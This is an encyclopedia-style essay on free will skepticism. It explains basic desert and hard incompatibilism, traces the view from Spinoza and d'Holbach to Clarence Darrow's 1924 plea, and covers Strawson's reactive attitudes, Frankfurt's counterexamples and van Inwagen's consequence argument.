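# Hard Incompatibilism and Free Will Skepticism: Blame, Hatred, Love and Gratitude Without Free Will

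## Free will, desert and the positions in the debate

Free will skepticism is a family of views whose holders deny, or seriously doubt, that anyone has the control over action needed to deserve blame or praise. Gregg Caruso and Derk Pereboom are two of its leading living defenders. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* (2022), they name as early advocates Spinoza, Schopenhauer and the Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva, who wrote around the year 700.

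Free will skeptics have a particular kind of desert in mind, which Pereboom illustrates in *Free Will* (2022) with a case adapted from Kant. A man on an isolated island viciously murders everyone else who lives there, and his hatred and rage are so ingrained that nothing will ever reform him. Because he is now alone, punishing him would protect and deter nobody, and no society remains whose members might have agreed on rules for dealing with murderers. Pereboom reports that many people think the man still deserves to suffer for what he did. A free will skeptic thinks he does not, but agrees that what he did was terrible.

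### Basic desert

Pereboom calls what the murderer would deserve "basic desert." He defines a person as morally responsible for an action in this sense if the action is hers in such a way that she would deserve blame or punishment that she would find painful or harmful, provided she was sensitive to the action's being wrong. The same holds for praise and reward if she was sensitive to its being morally exemplary. The desert is "basic" because she deserves the response just for having performed the action while grasping its moral status. It does not depend on the good effects of blaming her or on any social agreement to blame such acts, and the pain she suffers counts as good in itself.

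People often speak of desert in a weaker, non-basic sense. In 1955, John Rawls described a system of punishment in which judges and juries consider only what the defendant did, while the system itself is justified by its good consequences. People in such a system deserve their sentences only in the non-basic sense, because the system would not be justified if it did no good. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar account of blame. Skeptics have objections to that account too, but it is not their main target.

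A second imaginary case, from Caruso and Morris (2016) in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*, isolates the same idea. An all-knowing divine judge hands out rewards and punishments in an afterlife for what people did while alive, and nothing the judge does can have any further effect, good or bad. If someone thinks it would ever be appropriate for the judge to treat two people differently, even slightly, because of how they had acted, that person believes in basic desert, because no consequences could justify the difference.

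The proposal is a milder version of one by the philosopher Galen Strawson, who described true moral responsibility as the kind that would make it at least intelligible to punish some people with eternal torment in hell and reward others with eternal bliss in heaven. Critics objected that ordinary people mean nothing so extreme by desert, so Caruso and Morris let the rewards and punishments be as small as one likes. They make the judge all-knowing because many people oppose retribution on earth for reasons unrelated to free will, such as courts convicting the innocent and sentencing too harshly. They also allow that the judge need not have created the people being judged, presumably to avoid the objection that he would be punishing his own creations. Answering yes does not mean that the judge must punish, since desert supplies a reason that mercy or something else may outweigh.

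The test is limited because someone could answer no without doubting free will. She might doubt basic desert because she thinks suffering is never good in itself, even for a person in perfect control of what he does. Free will skeptics answer no because they think people lack the control that basic desert requires, so they have to argue about control.

This is why they define free will as the control in action that a person would need to have basic desert. The phrase can also mean the ability to do otherwise, the ability to act in ways not determined by causes beyond one's control, or the capacity to act on reasons. Pereboom chooses the sense in which the parties disagree about whether people have free will. Hardly anyone denies that people act on reasons, so there would be little debate about free will in that sense.

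Not all philosophers accept the skeptics' definition of free will in terms of basic desert. In *Further Reflections on The Free Will Debate and Basic Desert*, Michael McKenna defends his earlier argument that the debate can continue without basic desert. *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise separates the question of whether determinism is compatible with free will from the question of whether it is compatible with moral responsibility. The skeptics' definition is therefore a stipulation, but a useful one. Their claim that "there is no free will" does not mean that nobody deliberates or makes choices.

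### The positions

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. It does not imply that anyone could predict those choices in practice. Philosophers disagree about whether determinism would rule out free will, and about whether anyone has free will.

| Position | Would determinism rule out free will? | Does anyone have free will? |
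|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | No | Yes |
| Libertarianism | Yes | Yes, so determinism is false |
| Hard determinism | Yes | No, because determinism is true |
| Hard incompatibilism | Yes | No, whether or not determinism is true |

Positions with a yes in the middle column are called incompatibilist. Libertarianism here is unrelated to the political view. Compatibilists hold that what matters is how an action comes about, for instance whether the person acted without compulsion and could respond to reasons. They think an action can meet such conditions in a deterministic world. The table gives their usual view, but someone could think determinism is compatible with free will and still deny that we have free will, for example because they think conscious willing never produces our actions.

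Hard determinism, which denies free will on the grounds that determinism is true, was once the standard form of skepticism. Few philosophers defend it now, because physicists have not settled whether the universe is deterministic. It is deterministic on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as David Bohm's theory of hidden variables and Hugh Everett's many worlds, and indeterministic on at least one, the spontaneous-collapse theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber.

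Some hard determinists reply that the microscopic level hardly matters. Ted Honderich argued that causal laws govern ordinary choices and the electrochemical brain activity behind them, whatever individual particles do. Pereboom takes seriously the possibility that quantum chance almost vanishes at the scale of neurons, much as it does at the scale of bridges, which engineers build without allowing for it. If earlier causes made every action 99.9 percent probable, the remaining chance would make no practical difference.

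Hard incompatibilism, Pereboom's own view, does not depend on whether determinism is true. If factors beyond our control determine our actions, he argues, we are no more responsible than people whose choices someone else had secretly engineered. If chance enters into our decisions instead, the same person with the same reasons might have decided either way, and nothing about her settles which, so chance gives her no more control. Libertarians also propose agent causation, in which a person, rather than any event in her, causes a decision without anything determining her to do so. Pereboom concedes that this power would make people responsible, but he thinks the evidence is against their having it.

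The concession makes hard incompatibilism partly an empirical view. In *Hard incompatibilism*, the introduction to his book *Living without Free Will*, Pereboom (2001) bases the denial of moral responsibility on "our best scientific theories". A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accordingly uses "probably" when stating his conclusion. Galen Strawson goes further and holds that this kind of responsibility is impossible in any universe, deterministic or not.

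Popular writers are less careful with the labels. In *Once again with free will* (2016), published on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne described himself and the writer Sam Harris as hard determinists. Caruso, whose latest book is *How to Live Well without Free Will* (2026), calls himself a hard incompatibilist. Introducing him in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will* (2026), the physicist Sean Carroll stressed that Caruso's argument does not depend on determinism. The label matters to anyone rebutting a skeptic, because evidence of real chance in nature would refute hard determinism but not hard incompatibilism.

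### The responsibility that skeptics keep

"Responsible" has almost as many senses as "free", and skeptics reject only one of them. Caruso and Pereboom set out the rest.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind of responsibility. A hurricane can be responsible for destroying a city, and a baby for ruining a shirt, but nobody infers that either deserves blame.

An action is *attributable* to a person when it expresses who she is. Albert Einstein told an interviewer in 1929 that he did not believe in free will, and added, "I claim credit for nothing." A skeptic can agree that he deserves no credit and still call him an exceptionally original thinker, because the originality was his, whatever caused it.

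Answerability means being open to a demand for reasons. We can ask a wrongdoer why he did it and whether he thought it was right, and if the answers are bad, we can ask him to apologize or change. Some philosophers tie such demands to desert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), Pereboom justifies them by their potential to protect people from further harm, reconcile those people with the wrongdoer and help him become better.

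Another kind of responsibility is what the skeptic Bruce Waller calls take-charge responsibility, which a person has by taking charge of a task. Someone who agrees to organize a conference, for example, takes responsibility for inviting the speakers and booking the room. Saul Smilansky has objected that a person who takes responsibility in this way thereby becomes morally responsible. Caruso, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that if a snowstorm keeps the speakers away, the organizer had charge of the conference but does not deserve blame for its failure. Most people will agree. More contentiously, he holds that the same is true if the conference fails because the organizer was lazy, since the laziness also came from factors beyond the organizer's control. A compatibilist will see a large difference between laziness and a snowstorm.

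Skeptics give up *accountability*, the sense of responsibility in which a wrongdoer is a fitting target of sanctions and of resentment or indignation (two of the emotions P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes), at least where people take him to deserve them in the basic sense. Skeptics can accept that the island murderer caused the deaths and that the killings expressed his character. One could still demand his reasons, but the demand would have no purpose, since there is nobody left to protect or reconcile and no hope of reforming him. The only remaining claim is that he should suffer because he did it, which skeptics deny.

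### Determinism is not fatalism

Determinism does not imply fatalism, the belief that what we choose makes no difference. The Greek myth of Oedipus is fatalistic, because he will kill his father whichever road he takes. Many people who first meet determinism draw the fatalist conclusion that there is no point in trying, but if determinism is true, our choices are still among the causes of what happens next. Suppose a student passes an exam because she studied. Under determinism, earlier causes ensured that she would study, but studying still caused her to pass, and she would have failed without it.

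Free will skeptics insist that their view does not lead to fatalism. In a doctoral dissertation at Duke, Tamler Sommers discussed research on young people who felt that luck shaped their futures more than their own efforts did, and who coped poorly with stress and became depressed. Sommers called them fatalists and argued that a free will skeptic has no reason to join them or to give up ambition. In *Misunderstandings about determinism* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015), Coyne put "Determinism leads to fatalism" first on a list of such misunderstandings.

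The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky made the point in biological terms in an interview excerpted in Why Evolution Is True's *Determinism doesn’t mean that you can’t change your behavior* (2019). When someone learns from another person's example that one individual can make a difference, certain brain pathways grow stronger and certain behaviors become more likely, and learning to be helpless is just as biological.

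This answers the fatalist's logical argument, but only experiments could show whether people become passive when they hear that they lack free will. The answer also gives the compatibilist little help, because the skeptic never denied that choices have effects and objects only to how choices come about.

### The skeptic's case in outline

In its hard incompatibilist form, the case runs as follows.

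1. A person deserves blame or praise in the basic sense only if she has a certain control over her actions, namely free will.
2. If factors beyond her control determine her actions, she lacks that control. Compatibilists deny this.
3. If her actions are undetermined because chance plays a part in the events leading up to them, or because they have no cause, she still lacks it. Many libertarians deny this.
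4. If she caused her decisions as an agent, with nothing determining her to do so, she could have it, but the evidence is against anyone's having such a power. Defenders of agent causation disagree.
5. These are all the serious options, so it is likely that nobody has free will and that nobody deserves blame or praise in the basic sense.
6. Attitudes and practices that depend on basic desert therefore lose their justification, while those that rest on something else can keep theirs.

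Galen Strawson and Neil Levy reach the skeptical conclusion by shorter arguments that do not depend on whether determinism is true. Strawson argues that we could be truly responsible for what we do only if we had made ourselves, which nobody can do. Levy argues that luck, either in our circumstances when we act or in the traits we start with, undermines responsibility for everything we do.

Skeptics also appeal to the burden of proof. In *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society* (2019), Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom say that all skeptics are united by the belief that the evidence for basic desert falls short of the standard it has to meet, which creates a strong presumption against practices such as retributive punishment. On this view a skeptic needs only serious doubt, not certainty, because these practices hurt people.

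Skeptics disagree about what follows from their view. Pereboom, Waller and Caruso are optimists, who think that morality and good personal relationships would survive the loss of belief in free will and might even improve. Smilansky holds that the deep kind of free will is an illusion but that people are better off believing in it, a position called illusionism. Harris and Coyne have popularized a claim about step 6, that disbelief in free will removes the grounds for hatred but not for love. The six steps alone do not establish this claim, which also requires showing that hatred depends on basic desert and that love does not.

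Most philosophers reject the skeptical conclusion. Of the 1,758 philosophers who answered the question on *Free will* in the latest PhilPapers Survey (2020), 59.2 percent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 percent libertarianism and 11.2 percent "no free will". In the survey's comparison with 2009, compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 percent, while "no free will" fell from 12.2 to 10.0.

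The figures are at best a rough guide to opinion about basic desert. The question offered three labels without defining free will, and 2.5 percent of respondents called it too unclear to answer. Dennett, one of the best-known compatibilists of his time, defended a non-basic kind of desert. Philosophers who share his view would be counted in the 59 percent, although they may be closer to Pereboom than to Kant about the island murderer.

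## Hard determinism from Spinoza to Clarence Darrow, 1677 to 1924

The idea that people would stop hating one another if they gave up belief in free will is at least as old as Spinoza's *Ethics*, published in 1677, the year he died. Spinoza held that everything in nature, including human choices, follows necessarily from its causes. At the end of Part II he listed the benefits of accepting this, including that it teaches us not to hate, despise, mock or envy anyone. He did not mention any loss of love, although his argument in Part III applies equally to love and hatred.

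### Spinoza's stone

Spinoza argued that we have no free will because whenever the mind wills something, a cause has made it do so, and that cause had a cause, and so on without end. He answered the objection that we feel free by saying that people are aware of their actions and desires but not of what caused them, so they suppose that nothing did.

In a letter of 1674, Spinoza asked his reader to imagine a stone that something has set in motion. While moving, the stone becomes able to think and knows that it is trying to keep going. Because it is aware only of its own effort, it would believe that it was completely free and kept moving only because it wanted to. Spinoza thought that a baby who wants milk makes the same mistake, as do an angry child who wants revenge and a drunk who thinks he is freely saying things he will later regret.

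People sometimes draw too much from the example. If we would feel free whether or not we were, the feeling is not evidence either way. To conclude that we are not free, Spinoza needed his premise that every event has a cause that necessitates it, which he derived from the nature of God rather than from observation.

The letter was a reply to the German mathematician Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who thought a person free if no external cause constrained him. Spinoza agreed that people often act without being forced against their will, and was content to call that freedom, but he denied that they ever act without necessity. Tschirnhaus had also objected that necessity would excuse all wickedness. Spinoza answered that wicked men are just as harmful, and just as much to be feared, if they are wicked from necessity. Modern skeptics justify protecting people from criminals in much the same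 way.

### Why necessity weakens love as well as hatred

Spinoza defined love as pleasure, and hatred as pain, accompanied by the idea of an external cause. Suppose Peter has hurt Anna. On this definition, her hatred of him is her pain plus the thought that he caused it. Her hatred of Peter disappears if she learns that somebody else caused her pain, and shrinks if she learns that he was only one of several causes.

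Proposition 49 of Part III applies this to freedom. If Anna imagines Peter as free, she sees him as the only cause of what he did and directs all her hatred at him. If she thinks he acted from necessity, she sees him as one cause among many and hates him less. Had Peter been kind to her instead, believing that he acted from necessity would likewise make her love him less. Spinoza accepted this, and concluded that people love and hate one another more than they love or hate anything else because they think themselves free. He thought the same belief makes remorse and self-satisfaction so intense.

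The proposition therefore implies that both emotions weaken, but neither has to disappear, because Peter is still one of the causes. It does not imply that hatred should fade more than love. Spinoza preferred love on other grounds. He thought that hatred was bad for the person who felt it, and that a person guided by reason would try to overcome it with love or high-mindedness.

Spinoza expected that seeing things as necessary would bring calm. In *Ethics Part 5* he argued that the more the mind understands things this way, the more power it has over its emotions, and he gave two examples. A man who has lost something good grieves less once he sees that nothing could have saved it. And nobody pities a baby for being unable to talk or walk, but if most people were born fully grown and only a few as babies, everyone would pity the babies. The second example is doubtful, because the reason we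 don't pity babies may simply be that their condition is normal and soon passes. We do pity a baby with a fatal illness, even if the illness was just as necessary.

Spinoza recommended practice, because he did not expect anger to disappear as soon as someone accepted the theory. He said we should think often about the wrongs people commonly do, the good that comes of friendship, and the fact that people act from necessity like everything else, so that these thoughts are ready when someone wrongs us. He thought a small wrong would then hardly occupy us, and that anger at a serious one would still take a struggle to overcome, but a shorter one than without the preparation.

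### D'Holbach's physical causes

Baron d'Holbach argued in *The System of Nature* (1770) that a person is a physical thing and that the will is a state of the brain that prepares the body to act. Motives produce this state, and we do not choose which motives we have or how strongly they move us, because that depends on temperament, upbringing and circumstances. He concluded that nobody controls what he wills, because the strongest motive determines it.

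D'Holbach's main example is a man with a violent thirst who comes upon a fountain and cannot help wanting to drink. When someone tells him that the water is poisoned, he holds back, which looks like a free choice. D'Holbach replies that the man's desire to preserve himself drew him to the water and now keeps him from it. If he is so desperate that he drinks anyway, his thirst was stronger than his fear.

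D'Holbach's last step can't be tested unless we can measure the strength of motives beforehand, because he can call whatever motive the man acts on the strongest. His argument depends mainly on his other premise, that the brain obeys the same laws as all other bodies.

An opponent might claim that he is free to throw himself out of the window. D'Holbach answers that a sane man's wish to win an argument is not strong enough to make him jump, and that if he did jump, his violent temperament would be the cause. For d'Holbach, a man who jumps differs from a man who is thrown only in that the immediate cause of his fall is inside him, and that inner cause has outer causes. A compatibilist will reply that this difference is the one that matters. D'Holbach thinks people who say this confuse constraint with necessity. Socrates stayed in prison though the doors were open, and d'Holbach says that respect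 for the law and fear of tarnishing his name held him there as surely as chains would have.

D'Holbach then turns to fatalism, by which he means determinism, not the belief that effort is useless. His fatalist still fights fires and mourns his dead friends. But he is not vain about his talents, since he did not give them to himself, and he does not hate or despise people whom nature and circumstances have treated worse. He "sees the wicked without anger" and "cherishes the good with pleasure". He avoids bad people as he would snakes, and loves good people as he loves ripe fruit. D'Holbach was making the asymmetry claim more than two centuries before Harris and Coyne.

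But d'Holbach argues for the opposite in the same chapter. Critics had objected that if all actions are necessary, nobody has a right to be angry about bad ones. He replied that anger is itself a necessary product of human nature, and that a stone falling on your arm still hurts even though it has no will. We love the virtuous man necessarily, he wrote, and detest the wicked one "from the same necessity". He might have meant that the first burst of anger is unavoidable but that reflection can remove the hatred that follows, since he does say that reflection should calm people who rage at inanimate objects. He would still have to explain why reflection does not also remove love. The fruit example suggests an answer, because we can enjoy a pear without believing that the tree chose to grow it, but most people want more from love than that kind of enjoyment.

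D'Holbach defended punishment as a form of protection. He compared a judge who sentences a criminal to an architect who fits gutters to a house to keep the rain from ruining the foundations. But he thought society acts unjustly when it punishes people whom it has left without education or a means of living, and he condemned torture as useless as well as cruel.

### Priestley and Schopenhauer

Joseph Priestley, the English chemist and minister, saw the difficulty about love more clearly. He wrote in *Doctrine of Philosophical Necessity* (1777) that, as a believer in necessity, he could not hate any man, because God had made each man what he was and appointed everything he did. He admitted that the same reasoning applies to benefactors. He could no longer love them as the ultimate causes of the good they did him, but he could love them as its instruments, and love the amiable disposition behind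 it.

He treated blame similarly. He stopped blaming people for their vices "in the ultimate sense" but still blamed them in the ordinary sense, because a vicious person has a bad disposition that others must guard against. This is close to the modern distinction between basic desert and the kinds of responsibility that skeptics keep.

But if we can love a good disposition whatever caused it, why can we not hate a bad one whatever caused it? Priestley's answer depends on his religion. He believed that all evil serves a greater good, that God is father to everyone, and that even the worst people will eventually be reformed. These beliefs give him a reason to pity the wicked rather than hate them, but necessity alone does not, and an atheist such as d'Holbach cannot give the same answer. Priestley also conceded that the effect on a person's feelings lasts only as long as he can keep the whole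 system in mind, and that otherwise he is like everyone else.

Arthur Schopenhauer wrote *Prize Essay on the Freedom of the Will* in 1839 for a competition of the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences. In it he accepted that people are free to do what they will but denied that they are free in what they will. He thought that causes determine all human action. But he still attributed a freedom to our innermost being, which he placed beyond the reach of outside causes, so he is a less thorough skeptic than his denial of free willing suggests.

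### William James names the two determinisms

The term "hard determinism" comes from the American philosopher William James, who opposed the view. In 1884 he told Harvard divinity students that old-fashioned determinists were hard determinists, who did not shrink from words like "fatality" and "bondage of the will." The newer soft determinists also believed that everything happens necessarily, but they disliked the harsh words and claimed that determinism was compatible with freedom, or even that freedom was only necessity understood. Soft determinism is compatibilism combined with the belief that determinism is true.

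James called this "a quagmire of evasion". He complained that the soft determinists had taken over the attractive word "freedom" and so obscured a question of fact, whether the future is open. He was willing to give up the word and argue for "chance" instead. Compatibilists would answer that they are not evading the question, because they deny that responsibility depends on it.

James objected to hard determinists too. He argued that if a murder was necessary, regretting it means regretting the whole universe that made it necessary, which leads to pessimism. A determinist can avoid this pessimism by deciding, as Priestley did, that the murder was for the best, but then it is hard to see why anyone should regret it.

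### Darrow's plea

Clarence Darrow, an American defense lawyer, used the argument in court in 1924. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the historical skeptics about moral responsibility. On May 21, Nathan Leopold, aged 19, and Richard Loeb, aged 18, kidnapped and killed a 14-year-old boy, Bobby Franks, in Chicago. They came from rich families and had wanted to commit a perfect crime. Both confessed. Darrow had them plead guilty, so a judge, John Caverly, would decide without a jury whether they should hang.

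Darrow argued that Leopold and Loeb had not made themselves. If Loeb lacked normal feelings, he might have inherited the defect from a remote ancestor, and he had not chosen to grow up with money and a strict governess. Leopold had absorbed Nietzsche's idea of the superman at an impressionable age, and Darrow thought it unfair to hang a boy for philosophy he had learned at university. Nietzsche himself had ridiculed the idea that anyone could be the cause of himself. Darrow also used arguments unrelated to free will, including the defendants' youth and the rarity of death sentences for minors who pleaded guilty. Near the end he said that he was pleading for a time when hatred and cruelty would no longer control people's hearts.

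In September Caverly sentenced each of them to life in prison for the murder and 99 years for the kidnapping. He said he spared them from execution mainly because of their age, and that this was consistent with the progress of criminal law and with practice in Illinois, which had rarely executed minors. He considered the evidence about their minds and histories valuable to criminology, but said it could not affect his judgment because similar studies of other defendants would probably find abnormalities too. He also suggested that long imprisonment might be a more severe retribution than execution.

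Darrow saved his clients from hanging, but not by persuading the judge of determinism. Caverly set aside the evidence about their histories because similar evidence could be found for almost any defendant. A hard determinist would agree that such evidence is that common, and would conclude that nobody deserves to hang.

### Quantum physics and Honderich's answer

Newton's physics was deterministic, but between 1925 and 1927, soon after Darrow spoke, physicists developed quantum mechanics. On its standard interpretation, quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for some events, such as when a particular radioactive atom will decay. That left determinism an open question, and few philosophers now want to rest the case against free will on it.

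Spinoza's argument about the emotions does not require determinism. Anna's hatred or love of Peter will shrink if she believes only that he was not the sole cause of what he did, and a chance event in his brain would be another cause that he did not control.

Ted Honderich's answer to the physicists, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that we still have "determinism-where-it-matters", in our choices and our brains. This is plausible if small chance events cancel out before they can affect a decision, but they do not always cancel out. A Geiger counter turns the decay of a single atom into an audible click, and a person could resolve to turn left if she hears a click within the next second and right if she does not. Honderich's answer depends on nothing in the brain working like a Geiger counter, or at least on such cases being rare, and whether that is true is a question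 for neuroscience.

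## Whether responsibility needs free will, 1962 to 1983

Even if Honderich is right that earlier causes fix every choice we make, it takes a further argument to show that nobody deserves blame. Philosophers who drew that conclusion usually relied on what Widerker and Schnall, in *The Direct Argument for Incompatibilism*, call the traditional argument. Its premises are that if determinism is true, nobody could have avoided acting as he did, and that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have avoided it. It follows that if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible for anything he does.

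In the 1960s "free will" meant the ability to do otherwise. The libertarian Peter van Inwagen recalls in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025) that students learned the term that way, and he complains that philosophers have since given it too many meanings for it to be usable. If we define free will as Pereboom does, people without it lack basic desert by definition, so the substantive question is whether responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, or anything else that determinism would rule out.

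### Resentment and its exceptions

P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, thought both sides in this debate had neglected ordinary emotions. When he gave the lecture that became *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), compatibilists usually justified blame and punishment by their good effects on behavior. Incompatibilists objected that this left out desert, and that people could deserve blame only if determinism was false. Strawson agreed that the compatibilists had left out something vital, but he thought they could supply it without denying determinism.

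Strawson began with how much we care about what other people feel toward us. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way. You feel grateful to a person who meant to do you good, but not to one whose plans happened to benefit you. Strawson called emotions that respond to good will, ill will or indifference "reactive attitudes". They also include forgiveness, hurt feelings and the love that two adults feel for each other. Indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf, and when we feel guilt, we are demanding of ourselves the good will we demand of others.

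We set resentment aside in two ways. Sometimes we learn that the person did not know what he was doing, that somebody pushed him, or that he had no acceptable alternative. These *excuses* persuade us that this injury did not come from ill will, but we still regard him as someone we could resent on another occasion. At other times we learn that he is a small child or has a severe mental illness. Later philosophers called such pleas *exemptions*, because they lead us to suspend the reactive attitudes toward him altogether.

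Strawson called the stance we then take the objective attitude. We see the person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps just avoid. We may fear him, pity him or even love him in some ways, but we cannot resent him, forgive him, be grateful to him or love him as one adult loves another. We can fight or negotiate with him, but we cannot quarrel or reason with him. On Strawson's account, then, a thoroughly objective attitude would remove gratitude and mutual love as well as the hostile emotions.

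### Could determinism excuse everyone?

Strawson claimed that determinism gives us no reason to abandon the reactive attitudes. It would give us a reason only if it meant that some excuse or exemption applied to everyone. But determinism does not imply that all injuries are accidents, which would follow instead from everyone having good will. It also does not imply that everyone is abnormal, because abnormality cannot be universal.

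He added that our reason for exempting people is not that we believe their behavior is determined. As a child grows up, we gradually start to resent and thank her as we would an adult, but nobody thinks her behavior gradually stops being determined.

Strawson also claimed that we could not abandon these attitudes even if theory gave us a reason to. We can view a normal adult objectively for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of being involved with him, but Strawson found it "practically inconceivable" that we could view everyone that way all the time. He thought that if we did have the choice, we should make it by asking whether human life would be richer or poorer, and that the truth of determinism would not matter.

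Free will skeptics reply that our reasons for excusing some people apply to everyone. Dixon, who defended compatibilism in a dissertation, calls this the "slippery slope" from occasional to universal exculpation. Strawson himself provides a starting point for it when he includes people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their formative circumstances among those we tend to see objectively. If a brutal childhood should soften our resentment of a violent man, a natural reason is that it made him what he is and he did not choose it. But nobody chooses a childhood, and happy childhoods also make people what they are. Judge Caverly noticed in 1924 that evidence like Darrow's could be found for almost any defendant.

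Strawson's theory suggests another answer, that a terrible childhood matters when it leaves a person incapable of ordinary relationships. Most people are capable of them and so would have no exemption. This fits the way we treat children and people with severe delusions. It fits less well when we resent a man less after learning about his childhood, even though he reasons and forms friendships normally. But we rarely resent a greedy banker less merely because his greed must have had causes. Our practice of excusing people is probably too inconsistent to settle which explanation is right. Pereboom's manipulation cases are meant to separate the two explanations, since the victims keep their normal capacities and lose only control over where their motives come from.

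Strawson's remark about abnormality does little to answer the skeptic. If an epidemic blinded everyone, blindness would be normal, but people would still be unable to see. Similarly, the skeptic thinks that we all lack a kind of control, and her argument doesn't depend on the lack being unusual. Strawson admitted that his remark might seem "too facile", and he relied more on the claim that we could not give up the attitudes.

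That claim doesn't refute skepticism either, since someone may be unable to overcome a fear of flying that she knows is unreasonable. Strawson would object to the comparison, because he thought we can criticize particular cases of resentment but not the whole framework of attitudes, which "neither calls for, nor permits" a justification from outside. He compared the framework to our habit of learning from experience, which we did not choose and could not give up. But the skeptic's criticism comes from inside the framework. People already excuse one another on the principle that it is unfair to blame someone for what he could not control, and the skeptic asks them to apply it consistently. She can also deny that she must take the objective attitude toward everyone, if some of the attitudes on Strawson's list do not depend on desert.

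### Frankfurt's standby intervener

Strawson said almost nothing about whether a person whose actions were determined could have done otherwise. McKenna and Russell, in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, call this "a curious fact", because the compatibilists of his day cared so much about the question. Many of them held that a person could have done otherwise if he would have done otherwise had he chosen to. Their critics pointed to people with overwhelming compulsions, such as a man who would leave a drink alone if he chose to, but who may be unable to make that choice.

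In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt tried to make the dispute unnecessary by arguing that a person can be responsible for an action even if he could not have done otherwise. He was rejecting what he called the principle of alternate possibilities, which compatibilists and incompatibilists had both taken for granted.

Frankfurt's first example involved a threat. Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to make him do it, but he acts on his original decision. Frankfurt thought Jones was as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. An opponent could object that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example.

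In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not interfere. Black watches Jones closely and can tell what he is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would force him to decide for it, by hypnosis, by a potion or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

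Jones could not have done anything else, but he seems as responsible as he would be if Black had never existed. Frankfurt argued that a circumstance can make an action unavoidable without helping to cause it. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt concluded that being unable to do otherwise excuses a person only if it is the *only* reason he acted as he did. Someone whose actions are determined may also act because he really wants to.

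Some critics reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have shown the sign that would have made Black intervene. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the flicker of freedom response. The response seems weak if the sign is only a twitch, because it is hard to see how the power to twitch could make Jones responsible for what he does when he does not twitch.

In the 1990s, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed the main objection, a dilemma about how Black knows what Jones will decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains it as follows. If the sign shows that earlier causes have ensured Jones's decision, then it is determined, and an incompatibilist will not agree that he is responsible for it. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones may still be able to decide otherwise after Black has seen it.

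Defenders of Frankfurt have answered with cases that need no sign. In one by Alfred Mele and David Robb, a process already under way in a man's brain will produce a decision at a certain moment unless he makes the same decision himself at that moment, which he does. Critics doubt that the two processes could be related in this way. But the dilemma does not affect Frankfurt's general point that making an action unavoidable is different from causing it.

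An incompatibilist can accept that point, as John Martin Fischer showed in *Responsibility and Control* (1982). Black has no influence on what Jones does, whereas in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature produce Jones's decision. Pereboom and others have improved Frankfurt's example, and Pereboom bases his skepticism on where our actions come from, not on whether we could have avoided them. Frankfurt's argument is therefore a serious problem for the traditional argument but not for Pereboom's.

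Van Inwagen thinks that fault requires the ability to do otherwise even if Frankfurt's principle is false. Suppose Henry has promised to feed a friend's cat, but goes to Camp David with the President instead, and the cat starves. The cat's death is his fault only if he failed to do something he should have done, such as feeding it. If he had asked whether to go or stay, "You should stay" would have been correct advice only if he was able to stay. So if Henry has never been able to act otherwise than he did, nothing is his fault.

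Van Inwagen then adds a neurosurgeon who would have reversed any decision by Henry to stay at home, but who never has to act. He concludes that it would now be wrong to advise Henry to stay, and hence false that Henry should have stayed. This is hard to accept, because Henry breaks his promise for the same reasons he would have had without her. A defender of Frankfurt could reply that advice has to take account of what a person can do, while blame depends on why he acted.

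### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen is best known for arguing that determinism does rule out the ability to do otherwise. If determinism is true, he argues, our actions are consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past. Neither is up to us, so their consequences are not up to us either. He published an early version of this argument in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) and three versions in his book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983).

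The most discussed version uses the symbol N, where "N p" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The box □ means "necessarily", and the arrow means "if … then". This version has two rules.

- Rule α: from □p, infer N p. Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, such as that 2 + 2 = 4.
- Rule β: from N p and N(p → q), infer N q. If nobody has a choice about p, or about whether p leads to q, then nobody has a choice about q.

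Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, L all the laws of nature, and P any truth, such as that Peter hurt Anna yesterday. Hausmann (2025) sets out the argument in seven lines in *How to Make Beta Better*.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((P₀ & L) → P) | Follows from determinism |
| 2 | □(P₀ → (L → P)) | Line 1, by logic |
| 3 | N(P₀ → (L → P)) | Line 2, by rule α |
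| 4 | N P₀ | Premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past |
| 5 | N(L → P) | Lines 3 and 4, by rule β |
| 6 | N L | Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws |
| 7 | N P | Lines 5 and 6, by rule β |

So if determinism is true, no one, including Peter, ever had a choice about whether Peter hurt Anna. Since P can stand for any truth, the same holds for everything anyone does.

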